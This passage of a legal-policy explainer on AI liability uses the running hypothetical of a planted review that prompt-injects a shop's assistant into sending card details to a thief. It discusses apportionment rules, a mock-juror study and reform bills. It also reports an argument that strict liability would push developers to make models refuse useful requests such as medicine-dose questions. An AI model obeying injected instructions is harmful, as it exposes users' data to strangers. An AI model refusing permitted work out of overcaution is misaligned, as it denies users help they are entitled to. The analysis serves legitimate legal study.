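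If section 14 applied to both companies, the shop would owe up to $92,000 (its own 12% plus the thief's 80%) and the developer up to $88,000. The customer could collect the full $100,000, but no more. That would also be true if the jury had assigned the thief 50% or 97%.

| Rule | Shop owes | Developer owes | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 |
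| Joint liability only above 50% | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Several liability with section 14 | Up to $92,000 | Up to $88,000 | $100,000 |

The dispute is then over what made each company careless. The Restatement gives the example of an airbag that fails when another driver deliberately rams the car. The manufacturer does not owe that driver's share, because a faulty airbag is dangerous in crashes generally, not just deliberate ones. The shop could argue the same if its only failing was not checking the assistant's answers for accuracy. That argument is much weaker if the shop let an assistant with access to card details read strangers' text, since the obvious danger is that a stranger will exploit that access. Section 14 also fits a developer that neglected its safeguards against users planning violence, for much the same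 reason that a user's violence would not be a superseding cause.

However, not every state accepts the rule, and the difference can be large. In the Indiana Supreme Court case *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), a former maintenance man had robbed and murdered James Santelli in his motel room. The motel's owner had given the man a master key without asking about his criminal record, and had not taken it back when he walked off the job. The jury set damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the killer, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli, so Santelli's estate was left with $41,400. Under section 14, the owner would have owed about $2.05 million.

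An Indiana appeals court had adopted section 14, but the state's Supreme Court declined to. Under Indiana's statute, juries must count intentional acts as fault, and the Supreme Court had already held that the statute abolished joint liability. The statute also bars contribution, so the owner could not have recovered anything from the killer. The court did uphold an order for a new trial on the percentages of fault, and pointed out that a jury may assign more fault to a careless landowner than to a criminal.

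Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by blaming an intentional wrong they should have prevented. In 2023 Florida's legislature changed this rule for suits against property owners over crimes on their premises. Because a chatbot is not premises, the older rule may still help the plaintiffs in the Florida State University suits. The Washington Supreme Court (2003) took a position closer to Indiana's in a case about a fraudster who posed as a lawyer. It held that careless defendants are not jointly liable for damage that others caused intentionally.

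### Should a small share lead to a large bill?

Companies object that joint liability can turn a minor mistake into an enormous debt. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), Florida's Supreme Court let a woman collect 86% of her damages from Disney, although the jury had found the company 1% at fault. Florida has since abolished joint liability in most negligence cases.

The reply is that the percentages do not measure how much of the loss each party caused. The customer would have lost nothing if either the planted review or an assistant that would obey it had been missing. Several liability also has the odd effect of reducing what the shop and the developer owe when a criminal exploits their carelessness. They would owe the full $100,000 between them if the assistant had lost it through a malfunction, but they owe only $20,000 because a thief took advantage of the same carelessness. This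 weakens their incentive to guard against manipulation in particular.

The tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) object on different grounds, arguing that the third Restatement misstates the law on defendants who enable someone else's wrong, partly because it turns questions about duty and causation into questions about dividing damages. In an AI case, a judge who doubts that a developer owed a stranger any protection might let the claim proceed, expecting the jury to assign the developer a small share. The victim could then win but collect very little under several liability, whereas under section 14 the developer could pay nearly everything for breaching a duty that the judge never properly examined.

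### How juries treat an absent criminal

Where the percentages do matter, they are hard to predict. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an emergency operator had given a woman's call too low a priority, and her former boyfriend murdered her before the police came. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the city and 25% to the murderer.

A Georgia jury went further and assigned no fault to the unidentified gunman who had shot James Carmichael outside a CVS pharmacy. Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders* describes the $45 million verdict, which assigned 95% of the fault to the store and 5% to Carmichael. According to the law firm BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment*, the state's Supreme Court thought a criminal should usually receive some share, but it upheld the verdict because CVS had agreed to a jury instruction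 that limited the question to whose "negligence" had contributed, and the shooting was intentional.

Georgia's legislature responded in 2025 by requiring courts to presume that most of the fault belongs to the person who actually caused the injury, according to Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025). The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such laws, adds in *Comprehensive Tort Reform* (2025) that a judge must order a new trial if the jury does not assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault. These rules cover property owners and security contractors, so they would not directly protect a chatbot company.

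A jury may still be able to assign the thief a share of responsibility if he is anonymous. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* lets a defendant ask the court to add an unknown criminal to the case as "John Doe". The defendant must show a reasonable probability that his act was criminal and state every identifying characteristic it knows. The shop might know little more than the reviewer's username, but that could be enough to reduce the companies' combined liability by $80,000.

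### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

A law passed by the Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This requirement applies only to suits under the state's anti-discrimination laws over important decisions, such as hiring or lending, that an automated system materially influenced. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

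The act creates no new joint liability, which Colorado had already largely abandoned. In *Blakeland v Taghavi*, an environmental damage case, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the state's general statute rules out joint liability even when the damage cannot be divided.

Colorado's ban on certain indemnities may be more useful to deployers, because it stops a developer from using a contract to make the deployer cover the developer's own part in unlawful discrimination. Such a rule would help the shop greatly, since its contract with the developer leaves it so much to pay, but the act does not cover theft. It also leaves manipulation unresolved. If a stranger tricked an employer's recruitment system into rejecting women, the court would have to divide fault between the employer and the developer, but nothing in the provision covers the stranger's share.

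The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors may also want to blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay anyone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and taught them a simplified version of the test for negligence. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss:

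- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared fake kidnapping recordings online. A scammer used one to trick her husband into sending money.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast as well, and the fasting put him in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancelled the book deal.
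- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business data from the server they shared.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the system at least once. Where the company had contributed to the harm, participants did so in nearly 40% of responses about the novel and 37% about the deleted data. Where the company had not contributed, they did so in 16% of responses about the kidnapping and under 10% about the diet. People who thought of AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame them.

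In the second phase, participants learned that the AI system was not a legal person and had to divide the fault among the other three parties. Three people had started with identical answers about the novel: 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI system. One moved the system's whole 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25% and the editor's to 45%. In a state that reduces the award by the victim's share, the increase in the author's share would cost the author $15,000.

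Nguyen and colleagues measured this shift in two ways. Measured against a baseline in which the company absorbs the AI system's entire share, participants moved some of that share to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). Measured against proportional scaling, they did so in 26 of 95 (27%). The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer does for an employee, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed whom they blamed, but some participants may simply have reconsidered their answers. The study had no comparison group to rule this out, because every participant received the same instruction.

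In the third phase, participants learned how their percentages would determine payments and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed who would pay what. A third of them, chosen at random, learned rules under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold. For example, a victim with 50% of the fault might get nothing, or a company with 51% might owe the user's share as well as its own.

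Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold: 10 of 258 responses (3.9%) did so under threshold rules, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) under gradual rules. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they increased the proportion of responses on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who crossed a threshold tended to give new reasons without mentioning the rule. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, without any basis in the case, that the company had led the editor to believe the novel would be safe. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated his earlier explanation.

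Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single, indivisible harm. If the user had no money, the victim could then collect the user's share of the damages from the company. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. They accept that the proposal could burden small companies and that it would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 responses.

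Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault in an innocent company to make it pay. The experiment gives this some support, since only 2 of the 68 responses under joint liability changed from assigning the company no fault to assigning it some. But the estimates for individual rules are imprecise, and the one for the 51% rule is compatible with an effect of nearly 15 percentage points. They also cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, who found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar any award.

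The participants were not much like a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 online studies. They read a one-paragraph account of each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and decided alone. Deliberation might correct a shift of blame towards the victim, or a persuasive juror might spread it to the others.

The experiment also provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation, because all four cases concerned unintentional wrongs. Even in the kidnapping case, participants could not assign any fault to the vanished scammer. The proposed exception is also limited to unintentional conduct, so it would not clearly make the shop and the developer pay the thief's 80%, whereas Section 14 would.

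### Who can prove the shares?

Juries have no formula for setting figures like 12% and 8%. Under the Restatement, they should consider the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm.

The relevant evidence about the shop is largely the same records that would show whether its security was reasonable. The evidence about the developer includes the results of its own prompt injection tests on that version of the model, and what it told customers about them. The companies hold nearly all of this evidence, and each benefits from blaming the other. The customer can prove what the website showed her and that her money is gone.

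An expert could help divide liability between the shop and the developer by running the shop's assistant with several different models. If most competing models ignored the instructions in the planted review, the developer's model was probably unusually vulnerable. If they all followed them, the access the shop gave the assistant would look like the larger problem. The expert would need the shop's exact configuration and the original version of the model.

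A defendant that wants to assign part of the fault to an absent person usually has to prove that person's fault. Under several liability, both companies therefore have good reason to keep the logs and produce any that show the attack. Under section 14, the same logs could help the customer make the companies pay the thief's share, so the companies have much less reason to volunteer them. Colorado's new act deals with part of this problem for the decisions it covers, because deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

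Without such evidence, the police in the experiment's kidnapping case could not tell which recording the scammer had played. The fan had made one with the AI company's tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software. The company might have been careless, but nobody could prove that its tool had contributed to the loss, so it owes nothing under any of these rules.

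## What changes to the law have been proposed?

Some proposed reforms would make developers pay for harm that manipulators cause, even if the developers were careful, while others would protect careful developers from such claims. The shop's customer cannot find the thief and may be unable to prove that a company was careless, so only strict liability or a compensation fund would come close to guaranteeing her some money.

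### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability because developers profit from releasing powerful models while strangers bear much of the risk. Negligence requires only well-established precautions, whereas strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent better ones. That incentive matters for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. A developer that used every known defence might owe the shop's customer nothing in negligence, but under strict liability it would owe her $100,000, provided the new rule covered financial losses.

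Compensation alone cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

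0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

That is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court warned that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. A jury would have to estimate the 0.2% somehow, but Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates and must do so before any system has failed.

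Weil's reasoning also applies to jailbreaks, although nobody manipulates the system in his example. If a user jailbroke a system to get instructions for a poison and harmed three people with it, a jury could award punitive damages against the developer for the chance that the same weakness would have let someone kill thousands. The theft from the shop's customer suggests no such danger, so these damages would add little to her award.

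### Would developers stop teaching useful skills?

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft merely because its model taught programming well. Ramakrishnan expects developers to respond by making their models refuse useful requests, such as questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

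Weil answers that governments can reward the benefits of AI separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model refuses. Suppose that answering a certain kind of programming question earns the developer $1, is worth $10 to other people, and causes an average of $2 of harm through the few users who abuse the answer. Society gains $9 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses $1, so it trains the model to refuse. The developer would still lose $1 on each answer even if it received a billion-dollar research grant. Only a payment tied to this kind of answer would help, and a government would struggle to identify all the answers that deserve one.

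These figures are invented, but the reply is convincing for everyday skills. It is much weaker for an ability such as designing new pathogens, where society usually wants a refusal. Strict liability could be limited to such abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated code, or only in simple code, is harder to classify.

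*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes strict liability if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Harm within any 12-month period would be added together. Only developers of the most powerful models would be liable, and they could not use contracts to pass the cost to deployers. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving altered copies.

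The bill would not help the shop's customer or the Tumbler Ridge families, whose losses fall far below these thresholds. It also covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) criticises such thresholds because methods change quickly. Several older thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to a new stage of training.

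### What a bankrupt company cannot pay

Strict liability can also fail to deter the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The risk of this is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures. The developer's expected bill includes the cost of precautions, but the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion.

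| Safety level | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected bill | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer that considered only money would choose the basic level, although the comprehensive level is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful company can escape liability altogether. This works if a jury would accept the advanced level as reasonable care, because the developer then saves $10 million by adopting it. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive level, complying costs $200 million, while the basic level still costs an expected $60 million. On these figures, neither rule gets the developer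 to adopt the comprehensive level.

Weil's punitive damages are meant to close this gap, but he acknowledges that they work only if smaller accidents are likely to happen first.

### Negligence, with regulation before release

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law and make it easier for victims to use. Under his malfunction rule, a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, which would spare victims the cost of finding an expert. Many of the leading experts have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models.

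Ramakrishnan's two definitions of a malfunction lead to different results when a third party has manipulated the system. The shop's assistant probably did nothing like a crime or an intentional wrong, because a human clerk whom a thief tricks into handing over card details has committed neither. But it did violate a clear expectation of safety, since customers surely expect it not to send their card details to strangers. Ramakrishnan would also use these two ideas to extend the duty of care to some financial losses. Without that extension, the customer cannot sue the developer in negligence.

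A malfunction rule can be too strict. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that a filter is meant to stop harmful content, so every harmful answer it misses counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. If each miss made the developer strictly liable, the law would impose what Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Ramakrishnan's version is milder because the developer can still persuade the jury that it was careful.

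In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for now, since highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and that liability alone is not enough. It discourages developers from looking for risks, he argues, and could push a company already facing a ruinous lawsuit to gamble on even riskier models in the hope of earning enough to survive.

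Legislatures could reduce some of these problems by making a developer pay extra damages if it failed to investigate and disclose a harm, or failed to hire independent auditors. They could also make its directors personally liable if a catastrophe occurred and the developer had not hired auditors. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough without outside checks before release. Such checks might prevent many manipulations, but they would not compensate the victims of those they failed to prevent.

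In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose applying negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use of AI and the type of harm, rather than seeking a single rule. A legislature could then treat help with a biological weapon more strictly than a programming lesson, though lawyers would argue about which category a case belongs to.

### Protection in return for certified safety

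Ball, a policy researcher, would give developers immunity from tort suits over their users' misuse if they were certified as meeting a heightened standard of care. A developer could volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would decide whether to certify it. The standard might cover resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and monitoring for illicit requests. Several private bodies would compete, and the government would supervise them to prevent them from attracting customers by being lenient.

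A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the immunity, and the private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke the rules. Civil rights and consumer-protection laws would still apply, so a state could sue over misleading claims about safeguards. The immunity covers misuse by users or customers. The outsider who planted the review was neither, so the shop's customer could argue that her claim against the developer survives.

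The main objection to Ball's proposal is that victims of a certified developer's users would often get no compensation. The family of someone killed by a user can now try to prove that the developer was careless, but under the proposal they would have to prove something close to recklessness. The Tumbler Ridge families might manage this if they could show that executives overruled the company's own investigators, but a family that could prove only that a filter was badly tested could sue no one but the killer. Certification might still prevent some attacks, and Ball could answer much of the objection by making certified developers pay into a fund for victims.

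Open-weight developers would find it hard to qualify because they often cannot monitor use or keep their safeguards in place. Ball says it is "unclear" how to resolve this problem.

### Compulsory insurance or a fund

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer set aside enough money of its own. This would give a cautious outsider a say before release. The requirement might also end most open-weight releases of powerful models, because an insurer would have to price the risk of every future alteration.

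Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability. Weil objects that a cap would leave the public to bear the cost of the largest disasters. He thinks this might be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but not for AI, which nobody yet knows how to make safe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes sending part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

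Liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, so under negligence it does not help a victim who cannot prove carelessness. The proposal to extend joint liability that followed the mock-juror experiment has the same limit. A compensation fund could pay such victims. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers and collects the money from motor insurers. An anonymous manipulator resembles an untraced driver, and a levy on AI companies could pay for a similar fund.

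Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government compensation scheme but questions limiting it to AI. It would be odd to compensate the shop's customer because the thief deceived an AI assistant, but refuse someone who lost the same amount to a thief on the telephone. Many victims also cannot tell whether AI was involved. If every developer paid the levy at the same rate, a careless one would save little by improving its safeguards, so the fund would need to charge companies more if their models led to more claims.

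### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which is critical of the bill, quotes wording that would make a developer liable if its "failure to exercise reasonable care" is "a proximate cause" of the harm. In a misuse case, the developer could therefore argue that it took reasonable care or that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

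A year later, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By the next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

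Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the main rules:

- An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

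Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. The rule for developers is unusually strict for a criminal law because "should have known" requires only carelessness. It would most naturally apply when a user jailbreaks an agent and sends it to attack someone. If a stranger hijacked a business's agent, the business would probably not be liable unless it had knowingly taken that risk. The bill might not cover the theft from the shop's customer, because the assistant was allowed to read the data it sent out and did not break into any system.

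The hearing also showed that such a law will be hard to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws, and urged them to make developers strictly liable.

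In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are often the people whom manipulators harm. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### State laws, and attempts to override them

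Florida's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, called in September 2026 for a law against companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the companies. Any penalties in the state's current lawsuit would go to the state rather than to victims. If a chatbot "takes part" even when a user has defeated good safeguards, the law would come close to strict liability and would raise Ramakrishnan's concern about useful answers. Florida's legislature holds its next regular session in March 2027.

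Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A company is not liable under the act merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. The act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including deliberate attacks on its system, so companies have less reason to avoid looking for violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and these protections apply only to cases under it, so a victim can still sue the same company for negligence.

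California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy may change little in practice. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defence the statute still allows.

Congress could override all of these state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had defended the moratorium, arguing that fifty sets of liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium threatened to leave a "regulatory vacuum". In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for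 a proposal for a national law, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

The effect of a federal override of state law depends heavily on whether it covers only new AI statutes or also ordinary tort law. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill, would set a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules, while reinforcing the common law. Under that bill, the shop's customer could still sue for negligence. If Congress also displaced tort law without creating a federal claim to replace it, she could have no claim against the developer.

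### The proposals compared

The table assumes that the law allows the victim to claim for the kind of loss she suffered.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Effect on safeguards | Effect on open-weight release | Paid if the manipulator is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with punitive damages | Developer or deployer | The system caused the harm | Strong reason to improve them, but more refusals | Strongly discourages it | Yes, if the company is solvent |
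| Strict liability for catastrophes | Developers of the most powerful models | The model caused harm above the threshold | Focuses effort on the worst misuse | Five years of liability for altered copies | Only after a catastrophe |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule and regulation | A careless developer | A plain malfunction or other evidence of carelessness, and cause | Rewards reasonable care, which outsiders check | Depends on the reasons for release | Only if the company was careless |
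| Protection for certified developers | Usually only the manipulator | Something close to recklessness, to reach the developer | Raises them to the certified standard | Open-weight developers may not qualify | Usually not |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Whatever makes the insured company liable | Insurer can demand better ones | Insurers may refuse cover | Only if the company is liable |
| Compensation fund | Companies that pay the levy | The loss and AI's part in it | Weak unless riskier companies pay more | A levy on free models is hard to set | Yes |
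| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Lack of reasonable care, and cause | Encourages safer design | Unclear for altered copies | Only if the claim succeeds |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer or operator | Hacking damage and the company's fault | Strong reason to prevent hacking | May discourage release of models that can hack | Only if a company is at fault |
| Florida proposal | Company behind the chatbot | Depends on the final text | Probably more refusals | Unclear | Intended, for victims of crime |
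| Texas act | No change to tort law | No change to tort law | Encourages testing | Little | No change |
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | A company that is liable anyway | The usual elements | Little | Little | Only if an ordinary claim succeeds |
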